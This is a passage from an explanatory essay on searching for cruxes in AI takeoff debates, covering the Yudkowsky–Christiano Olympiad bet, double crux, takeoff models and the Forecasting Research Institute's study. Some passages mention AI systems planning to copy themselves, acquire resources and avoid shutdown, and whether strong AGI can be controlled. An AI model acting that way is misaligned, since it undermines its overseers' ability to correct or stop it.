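Some proposals failed because Yudkowsky couldn't translate Christiano's terms into his own. Christiano wanted to discuss when AI would make AI research go twice as fast. Yudkowsky asked whether a program that helped lay out a chip would count if the chip let researchers finish a two-month paper in one month, and whether the forecast would fail if journal editors stayed as slow as ever. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, including its actual bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of such a graph. When Christiano mentioned AI doing all of AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world.

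### Why they couldn't find one

Christiano concluded that people can claim vindication for a view only if it predicts something. He was willing to accept that the real crux of the disagreement had no observable consequences before takeoff, but in that case neither he nor Yudkowsky could say that events had favoured his side.

Yudkowsky thought they were failing because end states are easier to predict than the paths to them. He compared AI to something rising through the atmosphere. His confident claims were about what happens above the turbulence, when minds are far more capable than ours. He didn't claim to know much about what happens lower down, which depends on things like which laboratory tries which idea and what regulators allow.

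A forecaster can reasonably be more certain of the outcome than of the path to it. But if they think almost anything could happen along the way, each ordinary event should count against them relative to a forecaster who thought it more likely. Suppose Christiano gives a 60% chance that an AI product's revenue will rise smoothly, and Yudkowsky gives 30%. If it does rise smoothly, the odds shift towards Christiano by a factor of two. After five independent results like this, they have shifted by a factor of 32.

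Yudkowsky avoided such losses by forecasting the near future from trend lines, as Christiano did. Both would then forecast 60%, so a smooth rise would have a Bayes factor of 1. This is a sensible way to forecast, but anyone who uses it cannot also count AlphaGo as a success for their theory.

Yudkowsky fairly complained in return that if Christiano thought the world was unusually orderly, he should have been able to make narrow forecasts that ordinary good forecasters wouldn't make. Christiano didn't think his view was unusual. He expected to beat skilled forecasters on questions about machine learning, but mainly because he knew the field.

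### The terms and the score

Christiano first brought up the Olympiad in September 2021 as one of his examples, offering to forecast how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, each worth seven points. About one contestant in twelve gets a gold medal.

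In November, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem in at least one of those years. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on his estimate, had given at least 16% for the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that wins gold. He then noticed that the challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and kept his 16% only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if he won, and later said he would treat the prediction as exactly 16%.

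They scored the bet in bits. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to whatever happened:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\ \text{bit to Yudkowsky for a gold},\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13\ \text{bits to Christiano for none}$$

Someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano originally recommended updating this way, but a commenter objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05 for a gold. Christiano basically agreed and moved his recommendation to a footnote with a warning.

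The stakes were small even without this discount. Yudkowsky's expected gain was only 0.05 bits by his own estimate of 16%, because the most likely outcome was a small loss. Christiano's was 0.04 bits by his own estimate of 8%. Either of them would have needed at least twenty independent bets like this one to expect to be one bit ahead. Christiano said that such updates were slow and that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets. They had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could risk a big loss, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

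### What Christiano said he would learn

Christiano wrote down in advance how he would react. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a fast one, from 30% to 50%. This implies a Bayes factor of

$$\frac{0.5/0.5}{0.3/0.7}=\frac{7}{3}\approx 2.3$$

His numbers also imply that he gave AI a 13% chance of winning gold if takeoff was going to be hard and a 6% chance if it wasn't. If no AI won gold, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen only from 30% to about 28%.

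He also expected to learn something about when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A gold might raise his probability of it arriving by 2040 from 25% to 40%, a Bayes factor of 2.

Christiano also listed what the bet would not test. He said it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It would barely test the habit of extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend. It also wouldn't show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields or whether investors pour money into valuable kinds of AI before takeoff, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and it wasn't worth much. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

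These are most of the things Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about, so it is odd that Christiano still expected a gold to shift his view by 20 percentage points. He explained that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends on social facts and on how much engineering effort people choose to make, rather than on gradual growth in model size. If a determined team can suddenly master a neglected field, the same might happen with something more dangerous. This connects the medal to takeoff, but only if the medal comes from such a team's work rather than from steady improvement in general models.

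Christiano also wrote that his update would be "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in some years but couldn't solve the hardest problems. He wouldn't update at all on a silver or bronze medal, which he had given roughly a 20% chance.

### Silver, then gold

In July 2024, AI systems built by Google DeepMind scored 28 points at the Olympiad, one point short of gold, taking up to three days over some problems. They solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed, but this didn't count as solving the hardest problem under the rule Christiano had set for his 4% forecast. He had defined the hardest problem as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arranging things). Otherwise, it was problem 6. Computers can use brute force to solve a lot of geometry and algebra that people find difficult.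 In 2024, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the hardest problem was problem 3, which the AI systems didn't solve.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an AI that had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Neither AI solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, so no AI had solved the hardest problem at any of the four contests his 4% forecast covered.

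The bet still needed some interpretation. The Grand Challenge required the model to be released as open source before the contest, and neither company had done this. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, one commenter thought the result didn't yet meet the standards of the bet, and another thought it clearly satisfied Yudkowsky's version, which was about technical capability. The deadline was also ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had allowed until the end of 2025 while Christiano's summary required an AI built before the contest. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, the price of "yes" rose to 93%. The market later resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

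That was a reasonable reading, since Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule before anyone knew the outcome. A strict reading of the Grand Challenge would have given Christiano 0.13 bits instead of giving Yudkowsky one bit, a difference of 1.13 bits, which is more than either of them could win from the bet.

### How much the medal showed

Epoch AI argued that the 2025 contest revealed little about AI's abilities. Five of the problems were fairly easy by Olympiad standards and the sixth was very hard. An AI noticeably better or worse than the two that scored 35 points could have received the same score.

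Commenters had warned of something similar in 2022. One, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, went through the 2015 Olympiad and found that five of its six problems were of types that a specialised program might handle. Such a program could score 35 points and still be far from able to solve the final problem, which was in combinatorics. Another commenter argued the opposite, that solving the "hardest" problem might be easier for a machine than winning a gold medal, because some problems that people fail to solve have one-line computer proofs. Christiano accepted that both of his probabilities had to allow for a lucky set of problems, especially because AI would get four attempts.

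The 2025 winners, though, were general language models rather than specialised programs. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, whereas the 2024 systems had worked mainly in a formal language. This was arguably bigger news than the medal, but it weakens the link Christiano had described between such a result and a hard takeoff. The result came from companies that were already spending heavily on general models and had improved their reasoning, including in mathematics, rather than from a small team that had found an unexpected trick.

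The result also doesn't favor Yudkowsky's theory in particular, because plenty of people who didn't hold it had made better forecasts. One commenter gave 30%. Another believed most people in deep learning would give more than Yudkowsky's 16%, and a third took his side of the bet but thought their reasons differed from his. An early trader on Manifold bought "no" until the price fell from 58% to 40%, which was still far above either man's estimate. Under the bet's scoring rule, a 40% forecast would have beaten Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits, more than his margin over Christiano.

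The most serious problem with the bet is that it was about a date. Gold by 2025 shows that AI became good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, which is compatible with a slow takeoff. Progress toward the medal looked fairly gradual, with a silver the year before. Christiano first suggested betting on how long AI would take to get from an average student's level to a medallist's, which would at least have measured a length of time. But he expected that to take years rather than decades, and Yudkowsky expected such intervals to keep shrinking, so they might well have agreed.

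When the market resolved, one reader admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement. Neither man gave a new estimate for takeoff in that discussion. Christiano's stated rule would have put him somewhat below 50% on a hard takeoff, because the AIs hadn't solved the hardest problem. His expectations about dates have changed since. In November 2026 he forecast a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there was no slowdown. That is much sooner than the 40% by 2040 he had expected to reach after a gold medal, but he also had four more years of AI progress to base the new forecast on.

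### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2021 the two men also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which is much harder than Olympiad problems. Yudkowsky suggested that if a machine proved it before AI had much effect on world growth, this would fit his view of AI progress better than Christiano's. He thought such a spectacular feat could come before AI became profitable.

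Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% to 65% chance that a proof would come before the end of the world, with the lower figure applying if the world had only about five years left. He was more confident that the growth wouldn't come first. They didn't bet on it. Yudkowsky worried that growth might reach 7% for reasons unrelated to AI if the world lasted long enough, and he wanted someone else to forecast that before he named firm odds. Christiano decided that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because 7% growth would come so late that there was plenty of time for a proof before it.

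The proof came first, while world growth was still nowhere near 7%. Levent Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026 that he had found it while working with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

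If we take Yudkowsky's range as his forecast for this question, he would have gained between 0.3 and 1 bit. But he and Christiano would first have had to agree that the proof was "automated". Williams's headline credits a mathematician, while the title of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the AI.

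## Double crux and maps of the takeoff argument

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet by proposing one question after another. An alternative is to start with each person's reasons and work towards a question they both care about. People interested in AI risk have tried this both in conversation and by drawing diagrams.

### How double crux works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called *double crux*. Suppose one person believes A and another doubts it. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. The believer must be willing to give up A if B turns out false, and the doubter must be willing to accept A if B turns out true. In CFAR's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their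 clothes.

The two people first pin down the disagreement, which may only be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. They then operationalize it by defining their terms and choosing specific cases. Some disagreements disappear at this point, which CFAR counts as a success. Next, each person lists their cruxes, preferably before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a possible shared crux, each imagines learning the answer and checks whether it would change their mind. They then repeat the process with that crux in place of the original disagreement, and continue until they reach something they can look up or test.

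CFAR treats finding B as progress even if nobody can settle it yet, because the two people now agree on what would decide the matter. But B alone has to shift both people's views a long way. Ana, from the earlier example, puts 20% on fast takeoff, and Ben puts 80%. For B to be a double crux, learning that it was true should bring Ana up to about 80%, and learning that it was false should bring Ben down to about 20%. Her odds would have to rise sixteenfold and his fall sixteenfold, whereas the event in that example only doubled them.

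Ana and Ben must also disagree strongly about B itself. Ana can't give it more than 25%, because a greater chance of something that would take her to 80% would already have raised her above 20%. If she gives B 10% and Ben gives it 90%, their probabilities of fast takeoff are:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before they know | 20% | 80% |
| If B is true | 80% | 87% |
| If B is false | 13% | 20% |

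Once they know the answer to B, the gap falls from 60 percentage points to about 7, whatever the answer is. Until then they disagree as much as before, and the exercise helps only if B is easier to check than takeoff.

### Beliefs with many supports

Many beliefs don't depend on any single claim. CFAR mentions a conversation in which each person has about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are sufficient, and advises them to say so and continue however seems best.

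Suppose someone will hold a belief as long as at least five of eight claims are true, and gives each claim an independent 80% chance. The belief then has a 94% probability. If one claim is found to be false, the probability falls to 85%. A second false claim lowers it to 66%, and a third to 33%. No single claim is a crux, although the eight together determine whether the person holds the belief. Someone who expects a slow takeoff because of economic history, smooth trends in test scores, scarce computing power and slow adoption is in much the same position. Refuting one of these reasons should make them less confident, but they could reasonably keep their view.

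Lewis (2017) argues in *Contra double crux* that this is normal for difficult subjects. His own beliefs about them come from weighing many considerations, so cruxes are rare and double cruxes much rarer. If each person had a crux in 20% of disagreements, independently of the other, both would have one in only 4%, and the two cruxes would still have to match.

One defender of the technique agreed that this mattered. He would value double crux highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it if they could find them in only 10% to 25%. This is a good operationalization because someone could collect a sample of disagreements and count how often people find one. They would need a rule for what counts as finding a double crux, because two people eager to agree might accept a claim that wouldn't change their minds.

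The evidence that double crux works is weak. CFAR reports that even clumsy attempts seem to help people understand each other, and asks readers to send anecdotes about their own attempts. It also says its teaching is weakest on the central step, the search for cruxes. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the technique "preliminary/tentative".

Good reports from participants wouldn't establish that double crux itself helps either. CFAR asks people to begin with humility, good faith, curiosity and a belief that the question has a true answer. Lewis thinks these attitudes produce the benefits, and that people who already have them would do at least as well by discussing the subject as good philosophers do. To test this, a researcher could encourage every pair equally to be open-minded, teach double crux to a random half of the pairs, and compare the accuracy of their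 later forecasts. Agreement within each pair would be a worse measure, because both people could agree on something false.

### Drawing the whole argument

If a belief has many supports, it may help to see them all at once. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) diagrams important, disputed claims about AI risk and the connections between them. It leaves out premises that most people in the field accept and doesn't try to include every reason for or against each claim. Two researchers can use such a diagram to find the claim they disagree about, but it doesn't show how much that claim matters to the conclusion.

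The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which also included Cottier, tried to supply that missing quantity. Its members built a model in which each node is a hypothesis and each arrow means that the truth of one hypothesis affects the probability of another. The model's final outputs are the probabilities of various disasters. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) describes the part of the model about takeoff, which covers what happens around the arrival of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do.

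They summarise the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and an imagined sceptic as different answers to four questions:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will AI jump in ability around HLMI, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling over years or longer |
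| Will there be many comparably powerful AI systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on the first question, whether an intelligence explosion will happen, so it isn't the source of their disagreement. They disagree on the fourth question largely because they disagree on the second. In the model, a jump makes it highly likely that one project gets far ahead, because some project will reach the jump first. The second question is therefore the best place to look for their crux.

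The third row also shows that "no intelligence explosion" needn't mean a slow takeoff. Martin and Eth say that simply extrapolating from how farming and industry sped up growth suggests the next change would bring an economy that doubles in perhaps days to weeks. They then adjust this figure for how hard they expect further AI improvements to be.

### From the difficulty of intelligence to a jump

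One path through the model starts with the broad claim that small improvements in intelligence are difficult to make around the human level. Martin and Eth base the probability of this claim on recent progress in machine learning and the sort of evidence Yudkowsky used in 2013, such as human evolution and earlier economic changes.

If improvements are difficult, developers probably need more separate breakthroughs to reach HLMI. Martin and Eth assume the remaining breakthroughs are about the same size. If only four remain, the last one covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so one step could turn clearly inferior AI into HLMI. If a hundred remain, the last covers 1%, and the AI just before it is already almost as useful as HLMI. A large last step counts as a discontinuity if AI's abilities rise much faster than the earlier trend.

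This path matters only if software is the last thing developers need. If they are waiting for enough computing power, the question is whether an AI with slightly less of it would be almost as capable. The path also doesn't apply if the last piece of software is a "missing gear", without which the rest hardly works. For example, completing 99% of the work on a computer emulation of a human brain would presumably give far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

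Martin and Eth don't give a probability for a discontinuity. In a forum comment that seems to be about this project, Englander, one of its members, said they hadn't yet done much of the quantitative part or formally collected people's estimates. Some invented numbers show how the calculation would work. Suppose that the chance of needing few breakthroughs is 20% if improvements are difficult and 50% if they are easy. Suppose also that the chance of a jump is 60% if few breakthroughs remain and 10% otherwise. Then

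$$P(\text{jump}\mid\text{difficult}) = 0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1 = 20\%$$

$$P(\text{jump}\mid\text{easy}) = 0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.1 = 35\%$$

Someone undecided between the two would put the chance of a jump at 27.5%, and even a definitive answer about the nature of intelligence would move them by only 7.5 percentage points. The two results differ by 15 points because the differences at each link, 30 points and 50 points, are multiplied (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). Another link with a 50-point difference would halve the 15 points to 7.5. A claim early in a long chain is therefore unlikely to be a crux unless nearly every link is close to certain or the claim affects the result in several ways. In the full model, the difficulty of improvements does have other effects, such as on whether the first HLMI overshoots the human level.

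People can observe some of the inputs to this path, though rarely in the form the model needs:

- **The type of AI** is the easiest. It is already clear that the leading systems are trained neural networks rather than brain emulations, although a different type could still reach HLMI first.
- **The difficulty of improvements** is what the estimates of r try to capture. They describe today's AI, however, and the model needs the difficulty around HLMI.
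- **The number of breakthroughs so far** is countable once someone defines a breakthrough. Martin and Eth suggest that AI has had three major paradigms and perhaps ten times as many decently sized advances, but admit that they haven't settled on a definition.
- **The number of breakthroughs still to come** is knowable only afterwards. Martin and Eth infer it partly from forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, on the grounds that an early date suggests few remain.
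- **The gain from extra computing power** is measurable on existing tests, but may be misleading. In their example, ten times the computing power takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% on some test, exactly on trend. The smaller model can write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company.

The last example affects the output as well as the inputs, because the larger model is a discontinuity in usefulness but not in test scores. Martin and Eth mostly treat intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity, which they acknowledge is a simplification, so people who agreed on every number in their model could still disagree afterwards about whether a jump had happened.

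### A joint statement by opponents

Two widely read and very different accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

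That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre in Washington, where the participants tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, failed. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out the views its authors shared instead. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until *strong AGI*, which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

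Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on all the tests that leading developers were then reporting. Neither would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. They all expected that strong AGI probably would not arrive by early 2029, and that the world would still look much as it did in 2025.

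These agreements rule out most short-term bets, since both sides would make the same forecast. They do disagree about several other things:

| Crux | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors | Measurable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong AGI could come about | Present AI progress is leading towards it | Only through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace | None |
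| What happens once AI automates AI research | Progress speeds up dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back | None |
| How well test scores predict useful work | Some tests are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't mean that the work is easy to automate | Named tests, but both sides expect very high scores |
| When AI will stop failing at simple everyday tasks | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later | Partial: the flight booking |
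| Whether people can control strong AGI without solving alignment | No | Other controls will help | None |

The flight booking comes closest to a proper test, because Asterisk, the magazine that published the statement, also printed a standard for comparison. By that standard, a travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but won't send a customer to London by mistake. Resolution criteria would need to specify a failure rate. If travel agents make such a mistake once in a thousand bookings, an AI would have to complete about 3,000 in a row without one before a tester could be 95% confident that it was more reliable. The test would also take years to become useful, since neither side had a firm expectation for 2029.

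One of their shared forecasts shows the need for better definitions. They wrote that in early 2029 AIs would not be able to "independently discover new science". A year later, Alpöge found the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Both sides were wrong if that counts as independent discovery and may still be right if it doesn't, so the result doesn't favor either side.

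*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a longer list of disagreements. It disputes six theses, two of which bear directly on takeoff: that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Three of the others are about how to deal with risk, and a forecast about takeoff wouldn't resolve them. In a guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find middle ground between the two views, and say that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

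The joint statement said the two sides were working together on measures that would distinguish their two futures in advance. One reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and proposed a case in which AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 while people still supply the creative ideas. The reader asked whether *AI 2027* would predict a takeoff from that alone. This case is a better candidate for a crux than another test score, because the two sides might well give different answers. To use it, they would have to agree on how to count research tasks.

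### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A year after the joint statement, Kokotajlo discussed the future of AI with Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed about a lot (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They disagreed mainly about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

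If we treat Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, we can score the forecasts like the Olympiad bet. An explosion before 2029 would favor Kokotajlo by 1.3 bits, and the absence of one would favor Erdil by 0.7 bits. The corresponding figures for the Olympiad bet were 1 bit and 0.13 bits. Either outcome would therefore tell us more than its counterpart in the Olympiad bet, and the forecasts are about an intelligence explosion itself.

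A bet would still have to use one date and one definition. The 20% comes from Patel's summary, while Erdil said in the conversation that a "software-only singularity" was perhaps 10% to 20% likely over the next three years. Three years from November 2026 is almost a year after the start of 2029, and an event can't be more likely to happen by the earlier date. The difference is small enough to be rounding.

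Erdil named the software-only singularity, or software intelligence explosion, as the main crux. He meant one that continues for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out. That is nearly the same as the claim they started with, so CFAR would advise them to keep going until they reach something they can investigate. An obvious next step is to ask whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop, although the existing data on that question are mixed.

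The other crux Patel names is how AIs far more numerous and capable than people would treat us, and whether we can infer much about that from the good behaviour of most current AIs. This crux concerns how dangerous a takeoff would be, and Patel's summary includes no measurable test for it.

The two men also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated that year, and expected superintelligence to follow. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expected AI that could beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil's predictions are easier to check, except that some games have no ending, so it is unclear what beating them would mean. But a superintelligence could presumably do these things too, so if they happen, neither man will have much reason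 to change his mind. Kokotajlo's predictions are a better test of their disagreement, provided that they can agree on what counts as full automation.

If 2029 begins without an explosion, that will mainly be evidence about timing. AI might still automate its own research in 2031 and then improve as suddenly as Kokotajlo expects. To separate timing from speed, Kokotajlo and Erdil could forecast how fast AI will improve *if* AI research becomes fully automated, whenever that is. One possible threshold comes from Erdil, who described the explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, or twenty times the usual pace.

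## The Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes on AI risk

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock and Karger work, looked for cruxes on a larger scale with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 37 of them. From these forecasts, the researchers calculated how much each answer would change each participant's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

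The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the speed of takeoff is only one factor in the answer. Someone can expect a fast takeoff that goes well, or a slow one that ends in disaster, so a good crux for disagreements about catastrophe may not be useful for disagreements about takeoff.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people in policy debates rarely state the beliefs they start from, and that the institute wanted to make those beliefs explicit. The median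 AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments, since AI was only one of many topics.

The 2023 project therefore dealt only with AI. The institute recruited eleven "sceptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field, whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below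 $1 trillion for at least a million years.

For eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and held video calls that paired a sceptic with a concerned participant. In these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

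Even that small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group summarised the other's arguments well in a survey at the end.

Opponents who work together often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had done research with their critics, found that about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But those scholars had usually collected new evidence together, while the forecasters had mostly exchanged arguments about the future.

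### How far an answer would move one person

For each possible crux, participants gave three probabilities. Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event. They estimated P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of catastrophe if the event happens. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't happen:

$$P(U|\neg C)=\frac{P(U)-P(C)\,P(U|C)}{1-P(C)}$$

Take a concerned participant who puts 25% on catastrophe, gives some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. They must rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. A sceptic at 1% might give some alarming event the same 20% chance, rising to 3.37% if it happens and falling to 0.41% if it doesn't. In both cases, the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances, is the present belief:

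$$0.2\times 6.2\%+0.8\times 29.7\%=25\%$$

$$0.2\times 3.37\%+0.8\times 0.41\%\approx 1\%$$

This must be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. A person who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. During the project, one sceptic said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast might be too low, and raised it tenfold.

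Although the average change is zero, the person still expects to learn something. The *value of information* (VOI) measures how much:

$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,\text{KL}\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big)+P(\neg C)\,\text{KL}\big(P(U|\neg C),P(U)\big)$$

$$\text{KL}(p,q)=p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average gain in logarithmic score from forecasting p instead of q when p is the right probability. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

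The concerned participant's question has a VOI of about 0.0127, and the sceptic's has a VOI of about 0.0023. To make these numbers comparable, the researchers divide each by the VOI of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That VOI is 0.244 for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%, and 0.024 for someone who puts it at 1% and so has much less left to learn. The concerned participant's question therefore has about 5% of the VOI of knowing the outcome, and the sceptic's has about 9.5%.

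The researchers constructed these two examples to match their findings. The median value of each participant's best question was 5.3% of a crystal ball in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Many other questions had no value. In the published data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that AI-based cyberattacks would become both common and deadly by 2030. Eve's probability of catastrophe was 3% whether or not that happened, so the question's VOI was zero.

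### How two people can expect to agree more

The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how far an answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their probabilities of catastrophe are a and b, their disagreement is

$$D(a,b)=\text{KL}(a,b)+\text{KL}(b,a)=(a-b)\log_{10}\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

and the VOD is their disagreement now minus what they should expect it to be once they know the answer:

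$$\text{VOD}=D_{\text{now}}-\big[P(C)\,D_{\text{if }C}+P(\neg C)\,D_{\text{if not }C}\big]$$

A positive VOD means that the answer should bring two people closer to agreement, and a negative one means that it should drive them further apart. Because the two usually disagree about P(C), the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

Two people can expect the gap between their beliefs to shrink even though neither expects their own belief to change on average. Because they disagree about how likely the event is, each can expect the other's belief to change. The best shared crux in the project is an example. The crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut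 down in the real world.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a sceptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael (both names are aliases):

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

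With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the average gap between them after the question is answered is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because Blake thinks the reassuring answer is more likely than Yael does and expects Yael's estimate to fall. The compromise probability of 22.2% gives about 21.7 points.

If Blake and Yael had given the event the same probability, neither could have expected its outcome to bring them closer. Each person's average belief would have stayed the same, and so would the average gap. On the logarithmic measure, the expected disagreement could then only stay the same or grow. A good shared crux therefore has to be an event to which the two people give different probabilities. Ana and Ben's imaginary double crux easily met this condition, since they gave it 10% and 90%.

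According to the published figures, the gap would narrow by 5.35%, from 22.7 points to 21.48. The percentage is correct on the logarithmic scale, but Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have applied it directly to the gap in points, which slightly overstates the narrowing. By either calculation, more than 90% of the disagreement would remain.

Some pairs could expect the same question to remove more of their disagreement. Flint, a sceptic, gave a 1% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Riley, a concerned participant, gave 55%. The question should remove 23% of their disagreement, mostly because Riley's estimate of AI risk would fall from 30% to about 24% if testers didn't find the abilities.

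### What a positive test would mean

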